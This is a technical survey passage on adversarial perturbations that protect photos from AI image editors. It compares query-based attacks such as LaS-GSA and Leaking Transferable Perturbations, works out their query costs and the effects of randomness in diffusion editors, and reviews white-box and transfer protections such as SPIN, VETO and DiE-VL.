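Reehorst and Schniter nevertheless describe DnCNN's Jacobian as far from symmetric, and the survey *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) repeats that most practical denoisers lack symmetry. They discuss symmetry because a theorem about image restoration requires it to be exact, but an attacker only needs a direction that roughly matches the gradient.

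Denoisers are a favourable case because they should leave a picture's content in place. The noise-removing network in a diffusion model is similar. Graikos and colleagues explain that an ideal one has a symmetric Jacobian, though trained ones are not perfectly symmetric. But a diffusion editor applies its network many times, and the product of several symmetric matrices is generally not symmetric. So even if each step is nearly symmetric, the self-guiding prior may not work on the whole editor.

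### Staying within the budget

The other two parts of LaS-GSA deal with clipping. Under the L∞ budget of 0.1, a pixel value that starts at 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Once many values have reached their limits, clipping cancels much of each step.

Yeh and colleagues claim to prove that clipping never increases the dot product between the estimated gradient and the true one. The proof fails when the clipped part of the estimate has the wrong sign. Suppose the true gradient is (1, −0.1) and the estimate is (0.45, 0.45), which is what RGF would return after measuring only the diagonal direction. Clipping the second entry to zero raises the dot product from 0.405 to 0.45. Such cases are common because an estimate from a few dozen directions has the wrong sign in almost half its entries.

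Limit-aware sampling multiplies each entry of a random direction by a scale b that depends on how far the corresponding value can still move. This is meant to make the direction focus less on values with little room left. The published formula for b has a comma where an operation should be, but it appears to average the room above and below the current value.

If so, b stays the same throughout the attack. A value that starts at 0.5 has 0.1 of room on each side, so b is 0.1. When the value reaches 0.6, it has no room above and 0.2 below, but b is still 0.1, so random directions can keep pushing the value against the limit. Only values that start close to black or white get a smaller b, which is never below 0.05.

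Gradient sliding restores the step length that clipping removes. Suppose a step would raise one value by 0.06 and another by 0.08, for a total length of 0.10. If the first value is already at its limit, clipping leaves only the 0.08. The attack then moves the remaining 0.02 in the direction of the last movement, so the second value rises by 0.10 in total. It keeps sliding, and clipping after each slide, until it has used the full length or run out of sliding steps. Sliding runs on the attacker's own computer and uses no queries.

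The public code and the equations are better guides for implementing LaS-GSA than the printed pseudocode, which takes the sliding step backwards and doesn't multiply each measured slope by its direction.

### Results on three CycleGAN editors

Yeh and colleagues tested LaS-GSA on the same three editors as the other attacks, with the same query budget and success criterion. The last two columns show the number of queries used per protected photo, calculated by dividing the published average, which includes failed attacks, by the success rate.

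| Editor | LaS-GSA success rate | LaS-GSA average queries | LaS-GSA queries per success | RGF queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to blond hair | 85% | 42,917 | 50,500 | 75,000 |
| Adding glasses | 95% | 40,298 | 42,400 | 66,000 |
| Blue to red shirt | 40% | 79,934 | 199,800 | 373,800 |

LaS-GSA had the highest success rate and the lowest average query count on the hair, glasses and shirt editors. It used about a third fewer queries per success than RGF on hair and glasses, and almost half as many on shirts. On hair, the improvement came mainly from succeeding on more photos, since its successful attacks took about 32,800 queries each, close to RGF's 34,100.

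These query counts are still too high for most photo owners. At one query per second, the average attack on the hair editor would take almost 12 hours. At Google's 2019 price for image labelling, it would cost about $64.

The search uses most of its queries on the final improvements. For one photo, the score (the percentage of squared distance removed) reached 40 after 1,056 queries, 67 after 10,551, 75 after 31,651 and 94 after 100,000. In unsquared distance, the first 1,056 queries removed 23 percent of the edit and all 100,000 removed about 75 percent. Successful attacks can leave visible traces, such as parts of some shirts that came back dark purple instead of blue.

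### Which parts of LaS-GSA help

Yeh and colleagues also ran versions of the attack with some parts removed, on the hair editor only.

| Parts added to RGF | Success rate | Average queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71% | 53,237 | 75,000 |
| sliding | 76% | 48,849 | 64,300 |
| prior | 81% | 49,743 | 61,400 |
| prior and sliding | 84% | 43,694 | 52,000 |
| prior and limit-aware sampling | 80% | 51,871 | 64,800 |
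| all three | 85% | 42,917 | 50,500 |

The self-guiding prior helps most, raising the success rate by 10 points on its own. Sliding adds 5 points on its own and 3 when the prior is already in use. A larger step size might have had a similar effect to sliding, but the ablation did not include one.

Limit-aware sampling contributes almost nothing. Adding it to the prior and sliding together raises the success rate by one percentage point, while adding it to the prior alone lowers the rate by one point and uses about 2,100 more queries. Each point is one of 100 photos, so a rerun with different random directions could easily reverse either change. The paper attributes a rise in success rate from 80 to 85 percent to limit-aware sampling, but both of those versions include it and differ only in sliding. No version used limit-aware sampling by itself.

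This result fits the formula for b, which hardly changes the random directions unless a picture contains many very dark or very bright pixels.

### The later comparison on GANimation

Ruiz and colleagues included LaS-GSA in their 2023 neutralising tests on GANimation. It succeeded in 82.1 percent of attacks and averaged 3,767 queries. Counting failures the same way as for the other attacks, it used about 5,950 queries per success, compared with about 720 for IT-NES.

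The test ran LaS-GSA outside the conditions it was designed for. Ruiz and colleagues measure perturbations in the L2 norm, so they removed LaS-GSA's L∞ limit of 0.1. Without that limit, sliding and limit-aware sampling matter only where a value reaches pure black or white. They also allowed only a tenth of the original number of queries, but otherwise kept the parameters Yeh and colleagues had used on CycleGAN.

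LaS-GSA's perturbations were the smallest in the comparison, with an average L2 norm of 1.65, but it took a long time to find them. Its steps may have been too small for this editor, or it may have spent too many queries on each step.

The edits may also have been unfavourable, because smiling and raising the eyebrows move parts of the face, and the self-guiding prior is most doubtful when parts of the image move. But GANimation's mask copies much of the photo to the output, and J is nearly diagonal there. The comparison cannot separate these effects because it does not include LaS-GSA without the prior. Adding the prior to IT-NES would be a more direct test and would take only a few extra queries per step.

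Ruiz and colleagues left LaS-GSA out of their StarGAN tests, saying it is purely a neutralising attack. But the longer version of Yeh and colleagues' paper includes a distortion variant. It shows example pictures from editors that label street scenes, label building façades and turn night into day, but gives no success rates or query counts. In a distortion attack the error image is G(x + η) − G(x), which is zero for the unaltered photo, so the self-guiding prior can only help after the first step.

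## Can earlier attacks make later ones cheaper?

Earlier attacks can greatly reduce the number of queries later ones need, but the savings exceed the queries used in preparation only after a few hundred attacks on the same model. The attacks on editors described so far start from scratch on each new photo. Ruiz and colleagues instead attacked a small set of photos, extracted the patterns that recurred in the perturbations, and tried those patterns first on new photos. After this preparation, an average attack took 231 queries on GANimation and 136 on StarGAN, compared with 531 and 444 for the best attacks that start from scratch.

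### The two phases

Ruiz and colleagues called their 2020 method Leaking Universal Perturbations (LUP) and later revised it as Leaking Transferable Perturbations (LTP). Both versions work as follows:

1. In the first phase, attack a small set of photos with an ordinary query-based attack and keep the perturbations.
2. Extract the principal components of these perturbations.
3. In the second phase, run IT-SimBA on each new photo, with the components as directions instead of single pixels.
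4. After 20 steps without progress, switch to single pixels and continue as in ordinary IT-SimBA.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of arrays varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A few of these directions, called principal components, are often enough to approximate each array.

Suppose the first phase produced the perturbations (0.03, 0.04, 0), (0.06, 0.08, 0) and (−0.09, −0.12, 0) for three photos of three pixels each. All three are multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 0), so PCA returns that direction as the main component. On a new photo, a step of 0.1 along it changes the first pixel by 0.06 and the second by 0.08 in a single query. Ordinary SimBA would have to find the two pixels separately and might waste queries on the third.

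The components alone may not be enough, because a set of perturbations yields at most one component per perturbation. The first phase of LTP on StarGAN produced 50 perturbations, while a StarGAN image has 49,152 values. If no mixture of these components can produce the change required for a photo, the attack can succeed only by switching to single pixels. In the 2020 pseudocode, a counter goes up by one after each failed query and resets to zero after each success, so the switch happens when ten components in a row fail with both signs.

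Anyone implementing the method should check whether their software subtracts the average of the collection before running PCA, as is standard. If nearly all the photos needed the same change, that change would be in the average, and the components could miss it. Adding the average as one more direction would avoid this and take one or two extra queries per photo.

The published norms also suggest that LTP uses some components more than once. Even if every query succeeds, 136 orthogonal steps of 0.4 give a norm of at most 0.4 × √136, or about 4.7, but the average norm on StarGAN was 4.88. Repeated steps along one component would explain this, because their lengths add directly. They would also let the attack move further along the better directions, which SimBA cannot do.

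### From SimBA to NES

LUP used IT-SimBA in the first phase and then needed an average of 393 queries per attack on GANimation and 313 on StarGAN. Ruiz and colleagues used IT-NES in the first phase of LTP, and the averages fell to 231 and 136. The second phase still works like SimBA.

A likely reason is that IT-SimBA's perturbations have little in common for PCA to find. IT-SimBA changes about 150 of the 49,152 values in a GANimation photo, as estimated earlier from its perturbation norms. If it draws these values independently for each photo, two perturbations share fewer than one value on average (150²/49,152). IT-NES changes every value a little, in proportion to its estimated gradient, so photos with similar gradients will have similar perturbations.

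LTP also keeps some of IT-NES's advantage in perturbation size. Its average perturbation norm on GANimation was 2.42, compared with 1.82 for IT-NES and 4.87 for IT-SimBA. It succeeded in 98.8 percent of attacks on GANimation, the same rate as IT-NES and IT-Square, and in every attack on StarGAN.

Part of the improvement on StarGAN may be chance. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2021), in *Efficient Disruptions of Black-box Image Translation Deepfake Generation Systems*, describe the same two phases with the same number of first-phase queries, but report 155 queries on StarGAN, compared with 136 in the 2023 paper. Both papers report 231 for GANimation. The 2023 paper reports that results vary little with the choice of photos for the first phase, so a difference of 19 queries, which is far smaller than the drop from 313, may be about as much as one should expect between runs.

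On GANimation, the attack averaged 231 queries per photo, but half of the photos needed fewer than 20. The other half must therefore have averaged at least 440. For the photos that needed fewer than 20, the attack must have succeeded with the shared components alone, because it switches to single pixels only after 20 steps without progress. Some of these photos may have started with an edit only slightly above the success threshold, but such photos would help the competing attacks as well.

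At one query per second, an owner who already has the components can therefore expect half of their photos to take less than 20 seconds each. Such a short sequence of similar images would also give a detector much less evidence.

### When the first phase pays for itself

The averages of 231 and 136 queries leave out the first phase. On GANimation, Ruiz and colleagues attacked 100 photos for each of three expressions, with an average of 351.9 queries per attack:

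100 × 3 × 351.9 = 105,570 queries.

On StarGAN, they attacked 10 photos for each of five attributes, with an average of 928.4 queries:

10 × 5 × 928.4 = 46,420 queries.

Spread over all the attacks in the tests, this adds about 35 queries to each of the 3,000 GANimation attacks and about 46 to each of the 1,000 StarGAN attacks. That brings the averages to 266 and 182 queries, or about 50 and 41 percent of what the best competing attacks need.

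The first phase adds more queries per attack when it is spread over fewer attacks. On GANimation, LTP then needs 231 queries per attack and IT-Square needs 531, so LTP saves 300 per attack and makes up for the 105,570 queries of its first phase after about 352 attacks. On StarGAN, LTP needs 136 and IT-SimBA needs 444, so LTP saves 308 per attack and breaks even after about 151. The table gives the same comparison for LUP.

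| Method | Editor | First phase | Queries per later attack | Competing attack | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUP | GANimation | 83,952 | 393 | 531 | 608 attacks |
| LUP | StarGAN | 16,147 | 313 | 444 | 123 attacks |
| LTP | GANimation | 105,570 | 231 | 531 | 352 attacks |
| LTP | StarGAN | 46,420 | 136 | 444 | 151 attacks |

LUP breaks even sooner on StarGAN because its first phase uses far fewer queries. LTP needs 30,273 more queries than LUP in the first phase but 177 fewer per attack, so its total becomes lower only after about 171 attacks. For very large collections, the first phase hardly matters. Ruiz and colleagues extrapolated LUP to 100,000 images in 2020, where its first phase adds less than one query per image.

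These figures count every first-phase query as extra, which is too pessimistic if the attacker wants to protect those photos anyway. The 2023 paper allows the first set to be part of the collection that needs protection. On GANimation, the first-phase attacks averaged 351.9 queries, fewer than IT-Square's 531, so an attacker with at least 300 attacks to run would have no extra queries to make up. On StarGAN, the break-even point would fall from 151 later attacks to 129 in total, including the first 50.

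This assumes that the first-phase attacks succeed. Ruiz and colleagues capped each one at 1,000 iterations. If each iteration is one query, the StarGAN average of 928.4 implies that many attacks reached the limit, and some probably stopped before they had distorted the output enough. The attacker would have to finish the attacks on those photos later, though even an unfinished perturbation can contribute to useful components.

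An attacker concerned about only one edit could prepare for that edit alone. With 100 GANimation photos, the first phase would take 35,190 queries, and the attacker would break even after about 117 photos. With 10 StarGAN photos, it would take 9,284 queries, and the attacker would break even after about 30. Both break-even estimates hold only if components from a single edit work as well as those in the tests.

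Someone protecting a single photo gains nothing from running both phases. At Google's 2019 price for image labelling, the first phase on GANimation would cost about $158, compared with 80 cents for an average IT-Square attack. Running both phases makes more financial sense for an organization that protects many people's photos, such as a charity, a school or a photo-sharing site. The organization could run the first phase once and publish the components, and each photo's owner would then pay only for the second phase. But whoever runs the editor could also download the components, and might filter them out of incoming photos or train the editor to withstand them.

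### Why perturbations share patterns

The success of the components means that perturbations for different photos are not independent of one another. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that each architecture has specific vulnerabilities, and that new attacks can be built as sums of components from old ones:

η = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + α₃q₃ + …

The Jacobian J may explain this, because a distortion attack moves towards the patterns that J amplifies most. J depends on both the photo and the network's weights, and the weights are the same for every photo. If the weights largely determine which patterns J amplifies, attacks on different photos will produce similar perturbations.

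Earlier work on classifiers supports this picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one fixed perturbation can make a classifier mislabel most photos. To explain this, it collected the directions to the nearest class boundary for many images and found that most of them lie in a subspace with few dimensions. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) computes such perturbations from the patterns that the Jacobian of a classifier's inner layers amplifies most, and needs relatively few images. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) adds a theorem on why successful perturbations can be found within the main directions shared by many images' gradients. All three use white-box access, whereas LTP recovers something similar from queries alone.

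A neutralising attack depends more on the particular edit. Its initial gradient, 2Jᵀ(G(x) − x), contains the change the edit makes to the photo, so two photos will have similar gradients only if the edit changes them in similar ways. This condition is easy to meet with CelebA because its commonly used version aligns the portraits so that the eyes and mouth are in about the same place, and a smile changes nearly the same pixels in each one.

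The shared components may thus depend as much on the alignment of the photos as on the network. Shifting the test photos by ten pixels and applying the old components unchanged would test this. If the number of queries rose back to IT-SimBA's level, the components would be specific to aligned faces. An owner could still use them by cropping and aligning each photo first, but the perturbation might fail if someone else crops the photo differently.

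Another useful control would be a set of patterns that takes no queries to prepare. Ruiz and colleagues mention that Bhagoji and others attacked classifiers in 2018 by estimating gradients along the PCA components of ordinary images. Smooth cosine waves, which helped SimBA on ImageNet, would be even simpler. If either set worked nearly as well as LTP's components, most of the benefit would come from searching fewer directions, and the first phase would be unnecessary.

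### Where reuse may fail

Ruiz and colleagues tested each set of components only on the model that produced it, and not on other versions of that model, so an attacker has to assume that a new model requires a new first phase. If a service replaced its editor every month, and each replacement took as many queries to attack as GANimation, LTP would save queries only for an attacker who ran more than about 352 attacks a month. The service might not announce the change, and the attacker might notice it only when the old components stopped working.

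Training a model to resist attacks can also reduce the shared patterns that later attacks could reuse. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) compared perturbations for many images and found that a few directions accounted for most of them on an ordinary classifier. On an MNIST classifier trained to resist attacks, the perturbations were spread over more directions. If editors behave the same way, training an editor on perturbed photos would make each attack harder and leave fewer shared patterns to find.

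Each perturbation in the tests also counters only one edit, but an owner can post only one version of a photo. The same components might help find a perturbation that works against several edits at once. In the white-box tests of 2020, perturbations designed to neutralise one GANimation expression worked almost as well against another, which makes this plausible for that model.

### Reuse in attacks on classifiers

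Unlike LTP, a universal perturbation needs no queries on a new photo. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) adapted SimBA to find one using only queries. The attack builds a single perturbation for a whole set of images. At each step, it adds a low-frequency wave to the perturbation and keeps the change if the summed probability of the images' original labels falls.

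The preparation needs far more queries, because testing one candidate requires one query per image in the set. With 1,000 photos of skin lesions and 5,000 iterations, the search takes between 5 and 10 million queries. The number of queries in LTP's entire first phase on GANimation would be enough to test only 105 candidates.

Under an L2 limit, the resulting perturbations changed the label of more than 70 percent of new skin photos on all three classifiers tested. On chest X-rays, the rate was 40 to 50 percent. Most X-rays ended up labelled as pneumonia, whatever their original label, so the rate could hardly exceed one half. Koga and Takemoto compared sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 skin photos and found that larger sets gave better results on new images. Ten photos per edit were enough for LTP on StarGAN, probably because its second phase adjusts the perturbation to each new photo.

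Without sending the protected photo to the model, the owner also can't tell whether a universal perturbation has failed on it. Checking would take one query per photo, and the owner could then use LTP on the photos where the perturbation failed.

*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) stores experience in a neural network instead of a list of components. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. At each step, the program receives the image and the classifier's scores, picks five of the image's 3,072 values, and changes each by up to 0.05. It gets a reward when the probability of the true class falls.

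They trained it on half of the test images and compared it with Square Attack on the other half, with an L2 budget of 0.3. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Dataset | Classifier | Trained attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 59% / 315 | 53% / 335 |
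| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 64% / 259 | 61% / 350 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 28% / 332 | 31% / 344 |
| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 45% / 285 | 48% / 263 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 60% / 255 | 48% / 273 |
| SVHN | ViT-B/16 | 32% / 344 | 29% / 262 |

The trained attack has the higher success rate in four of the six rows, but no row shows a reduction in queries close to LTP's. Domico and colleagues highlight a larger gain for VGG-16 on SVHN, where success rose by 17 percentage points with 31 percent fewer queries. This came from a second version of their attack, which has no fixed budget. Its perturbations had an average norm of 0.42, against 0.30 for Square Attack, so the comparison favours the trained attack.

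Experience from earlier attacks helped modestly, raising the success rate by up to 13.2 percent and reducing the number of queries by up to 16.9 percent over the course of training. But every training step also takes a query. A single pass over the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images at about 300 queries each would take 1.5 million queries, many times the number used in LTP's first phase. Krone and colleagues exclude attacks with a training phase from their comparison because the usual goal is to attack each image independently with as few queries as possible.

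Domico and colleagues suggest that a trained attack could adapt to a new classifier with less training than one starting from scratch. If the same were true of LTP's components, a new version of an editor would need only a short update instead of a full first phase, but neither group tested this kind of adaptation.

For diffusion editors, *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) presents a single perturbation for all photos, but trains it on an open surrogate model instead of querying the target.

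## Do these attacks work on diffusion editors and commercial services?

No published study appears to have run SimBA, Square Attack or NES on the input image of a diffusion editor and counted the queries. Such a search would probably be slow and expensive, because each query takes many seconds, may cost money and returns a partly random picture. Researchers therefore use gradient-based attacks to protect photos against open diffusion editors, and transfer attacks to protect them against commercial services.

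### What a query returns

The GAN editors in the earlier tests turn a photo into an output in a single pass, and the same input always gives the same output. A diffusion editor starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the photo and the instruction. *DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two open editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, that receive the photo by two routes. An encoder compresses it into an array of numbers that carries its structure and appearance. A vision-language model also receives the photo, along with the instruction, and the diffusion model uses its output to determine what to change. After the last denoising step, a decoder turns the resulting array into a picture.

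*SPIN* writes the result as G(x, c; ω), where ω stands for the random numbers drawn during generation. Two queries with the same photo and instruction can therefore return different pictures and different losses. Distortion attacks measure the distance from a normal output, but two normal outputs already differ, so the loss can exceed the success threshold without any perturbation. Neutralising attacks at least have a fixed target, the original photo.

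Diffusion editors take free-text instructions, whereas the StarGAN tests had five attributes. *DeContext as Defense* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2025) uses a pool of 60 instructions to make one perturbation work against many edits. Testing every candidate image on all 60 would raise the 531 queries that IT-Square needed on GANimation to 31,860.

The encoder and decoder do not reproduce a photo exactly, so the output can differ from the original even when the editor changes nothing. The threshold for a neutralising attack has to allow for this. Nasery and colleagues also sent commercial editors larger pictures, up to 1024 by 1024 pixels. A picture of that size has about 3.1 million values, 64 times as many as one in the StarGAN tests. With the same number of random directions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients would be only an eighth of its value in those tests.

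Services return images with brightness values rounded to whole levels. This rounding harms the attack less than rounding the input does, because averaging over many pixels can still reveal a small change. If a perturbation raises every output value by a tenth of a level, about one value in ten moves up to the next level, and the average rises accordingly. Lossy compression such as JPEG also discards fine detail, which can hide small differences between two outputs.

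Finally, the attacker gets no loss value when the service refuses a request, and the service's behaviour may change during the search. Nasery and colleagues found that their success rate against Grok fluctuated between early and mid-June 2026, and they suspect that providers update such services without notice.

### How randomness hides progress

Suppose the loss of any given image varies between queries with a standard deviation of σ, and a new perturbation lowers the average loss by Δ. The attacker queries the old and new images n times each and compares the two averages. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For a real improvement to show up 95 percent of the time, Δ has to be 1.645 times this value, which gives

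n = 2 · (1.645 · σ/Δ)² ≈ 5.4 · (σ/Δ)².

If the step improves the loss by a fifth of the standard deviation, n is about 135, or 270 queries for one comparison.

| Improvement Δ | Chance that one query each gives the right answer | Repeats of each image for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 76% | 6 |
| σ/2 | 64% | 22 |
| σ/5 | 56% | 135 |
| σ/10 | 53% | 541 |

Each accepted step may well lower the loss by less than a fifth of σ, the standard deviation of the loss across repeated queries of the same image. On GANimation, IT-SimBA reduced the loss from roughly 0.0215 to 0.005 in about 148 accepted steps, or 0.00011 per step. That equals σ/5 only if σ is 2.6 percent of the starting loss. If σ were 10 percent of the starting loss, each image would need about 2,000 repeated queries.

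An attacker can use fewer queries, however, by accepting less than 95 percent certainty about each step. Suppose that one sign of a SimBA step lowers the loss by σ/5 and the other raises it by the same amount. An attacker who queries each sign once and keeps the better result will choose correctly 61 percent of the time. Wrong choices undo much of the progress, so each step achieves on average 22 percent of what a correct step would. The attacker then needs about 4.5 steps, or nine queries, to match one correct step.

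The drawback is a larger perturbation. Because SimBA's steps are orthogonal, taking 4.5 times as many multiplies the L2 norm by about 2.1. On GANimation, IT-SimBA's average norm would rise from 4.9 to about 10, twice IT-Square's budget. NES also relies on errors in individual measurements cancelling out, but it can combine many directions before it changes the image.

Random search has a further problem if it stores the best loss so far. A poor image may score unusually well by chance, and the search then rejects better images because their typical scores are worse than that lucky one. An image may also pass the success threshold by chance. The attacker would therefore have to query the current image again from time to time and test the final one repeatedly.

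### Why a fixed seed helps

The random numbers in ω usually come from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. If the attacker can fix the seed, the old and new images go through the same random process, and much of the variation cancels when their losses are compared. If the two losses have a correlation of ρ, the number of repeats falls to

n ≈ 5.4 · (1 − ρ) · (σ/Δ)².

For an improvement of σ/5, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the repeats from 135 to 14, and a correlation of 0.99 reduces them to two.

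But whoever later edits the photo will use a different seed. Shen and colleagues warn that a perturbation optimised for one combination of instruction, noise and denoising step will fail on others. Their white-box method therefore draws a new combination at each optimisation step. *SPIN* instead draws several sets of noise at the start and keeps them throughout. In tests with new seeds, its perturbations still succeeded on 90 percent of edits with Stable Diffusion 3 and 94 percent with InstructPix2Pix.

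A querying attacker could similarly keep a small set of seeds and compare every pair of images on all of them. With five seeds, each candidate would take five queries. The service must let users choose the seed, and the attacker needs enough seeds for the perturbation to work on seeds outside the set.

### Evidence from noisy classifiers

Some classifier defences add random noise to every input, so results against them suggest how the search methods might cope with an editor whose output varies randomly. In the BlackboxBench results described earlier, such noise more than halved SimBA's success rate but lowered NES's much less.

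NES does not always work so well. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested attackers who alter their queries so that a detector will not recognise them as near-copies. When the attackers did this by adding uniform or Gaussian noise, NES failed completely. The amount of noise may explain the difference, since noise that disguises a query has to be large compared with the tiny changes that NES measures. NES could use larger changes, but it would then estimate the slope near the photo less accurately.

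Square Attack should tolerate noise better than SimBA early in a search, because its first squares alter thousands of values at once and can change the loss more. Its later squares are small, so noise could hide their effects. Fu and colleagues note that the designers of both gradient-estimating and random-search attacks focused on generating good candidates efficiently and overlooked random noise in the query responses.

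None of these results transfers directly to editors, because a new seed can change the clothes, the lighting or the whole background of an edited photo, whereas input noise shifts a classifier's scores only slightly.

### What a search would cost

Nasery and colleagues estimate that a direct query attack on a commercial editor, which they assume takes thousands of queries, would cost over $50 per photo, with a delay of 15 to 30 seconds per call. For illustration, the table below uses 5 cents per query, the price if $50 bought 1,000 queries. The query counts come from the earlier tests on GAN editors, and the times assume that queries run one after another.

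| Search | Queries | Time | Cost at 5 cents per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP, with components already prepared | 231 | 1 to 2 hours | $12 |
| IT-Square on GANimation | 531 | 2 to 4 hours | $27 |
| LaS-GSA on the hair editor | 42,917 | 7 to 15 days | $2,146 |
| IT-Square, each query repeated 135 times | 71,685 | 12 to 25 days | $3,584 |
| First phase of LTP on GANimation | 105,570 | 18 to 37 days | $5,279 |

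The costs in the first two rows look affordable for a very important photo. But they are based on the assumption that a large diffusion editor is as easy to attack as a small GAN, returns the same picture every time and receives only one instruction.

Parallel queries would save time but not money. IT-NES needed 598 queries on GANimation, or about 12 rounds of 50, so the search would take three to six minutes if a service answered all 50 queries in a round at once. An attacker can also run repeats of the same image in parallel, so without tight rate limits, randomness mainly makes the attack more expensive.

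Someone who runs an open editor on their own computer pays no fee per query, but they also have the weights, so they can compute gradients and have little reason to search without them. Zhao and colleagues timed five gradient-based protections on one professional graphics card. The fastest took 52 seconds per photo and the slowest took 30 minutes. The one that used the most memory needed 57 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer has.

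### The nearest thing to a query attack

Two pieces of work come close to a query attack on a diffusion editor. *UniDef* (2026) observes that the gradients of different diffusion models become more alike over the complete denoising process. It uses finite differences to approximate the gradient of that whole process, so that the perturbation depends less on one model. ZOO and NES are also based on finite differences, but *UniDef* aims for a perturbation that transfers, and it computes its estimate inside a model the owner holds, whereas a query attack uses only the pictures a remote service returns.

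Nasery and colleagues ran Square Attack against a live service, OpenAI's public moderation tool, which returns scores for prohibited content. They gave the attack 500 steps to raise a photo's score, then sent the result to three commercial editors to see whether they would refuse it. The attack triggered refusals on 4.1 percent of photos with GPT-Image, 0.7 percent with Grok and none with Gemini. The public tool is separate from the filters inside the editors, even OpenAI's own, so raising its score rarely led to a refusal. The test did not measure how Square Attack would perform on the pictures an editor returns.

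### Gradient-based protection of open editors

White-box methods are much more developed than black-box ones. The most direct one would compute the gradient of the finished picture through every denoising step, but this takes a lot of memory and time, so researchers look for an earlier point in the process where a small change will spoil the result.

*SPIN* predicts the finished result from an early step. In a flow-matching model such as Stable Diffusion 3, the partly noisy array at time t is

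z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε,

where z₀ is the finished array and ε is noise. The network predicts v, the difference ε − z₀. Subtracting t · v from z_t gives z₀, so one prediction yields an estimate of the finished edit. *SPIN* changes the photo to push several such estimates away from the normal edit. With an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, success fell only from 90 and 94 percent to 85 and 91 percent when the editors received instructions that the method had not used.

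Other methods interfere with attention, the mechanism by which each patch of the new picture draws on patches of the original. Shen and colleagues first tried a standard attack on the editor FLUX Kontext, maximising its training error, but this caused only mild blur and lighting changes and left the person's face clear. When they instead manually removed the attention from the new picture to the original photo, the editor worked from the text alone. Their protection, DeContext, approximates this with a perturbation that lowers those attention weights.

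The standard attack's failure suggests that querying attackers, who cannot see attention weights, may also fail. But it does not show whether a search could work, because the attack maximised an error inside the model, while a querying attacker would measure the finished picture.

*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania et al., 2026) spreads the attention out instead of reducing it, by maximising its entropy, −Σ A log A, where A is an attention weight. If a patch gives weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to four patches of the photo, the entropy is 0.17. With four equal weights it is 1.39, and the attention no longer picks out the relevant detail. The method works with an empty instruction, so the photo's owner doesn't have to guess what the edit will be.

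Grebe and colleagues tested the attack on FLUX.2, an editor with 32 billion parameters, with a budget of only 4 brightness levels. The share of edits that succeeded fell from 78.7 to 0.7 percent when the edit kept the original scene, and from 83.3 to 6.0 percent when it placed the person or object in a new one. Human raters saw similar drops. With DeContext, 42 percent of new-scene edits still succeeded, even at a budget of 32 levels. The perturbations also worked on fine-tuned and distilled versions of FLUX.2, which matters because many people use modified copies of open models.

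*Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lowers attention in the region that the instruction refers to and raises it elsewhere, so that the edit lands in the wrong place. *Copying As Defense* (2026) aims to neutralise the edit by making the editor copy its input. *DiffVax* (Ozden, Kara and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce perturbations for new photos without optimising each perturbation separately. Grebe and colleagues point out that this training is resource-intensive and has to be repeated for each new editor.

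### How far perturbations transfer

Transfer attacks need no queries, but they depend on what the surrogate and the target have in common. Zhao and colleagues built their perturbations using only the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, then tested the same protected photos on Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. A separate model scored how well each edit followed its instruction on a scale from 0 to 10.

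| Protection | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.85 | 9.29 |
| EditShield | 8.78 | 9.29 |
| DeContext | 6.94 | 8.49 |
| NullEdit | 5.70 | 8.42 |
| DiE-VL | 1.10 | 2.39 |

EditShield disturbs the image encoder of Step1X-Edit but had almost no effect even on that editor. NullEdit also targets a vision-language model, steering it towards the output it would give if the user had requested no edit. It helped on Step1X-Edit but transferred poorly to other editors.

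DiE-VL's result is impressive, but the attacker had white-box access to Qwen2.5-VL, a main part of both editors. *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (2026) similarly assumes that a photo's owner can use the target editor's visual encoders or those of a model with a similar design. The owner cannot check whether a model's design is similar to a commercial editor's if the editor's maker keeps the architecture secret. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* also tests its perturbation on open models (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and InstructPix2Pix).

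Transfer can fail badly on face-swapping models. In *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the published versions of five older protections, including the 2020 white-box method of Ruiz and colleagues, on four face-swapping models and on StarGAN v2, a face editor. The table gives the percentage of outputs that counted as visibly disrupted under the usual threshold of 0.05.

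| Protection | SimSwap | InfoSwap | UniFace | E4S | StarGAN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMUA | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 54.9 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.2 | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 35.9 |
| DF-RAP | 98.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| IDFM | 0.2 | 62.6 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 48.0 |
| Ruiz and colleagues | 0.1 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40.2 |

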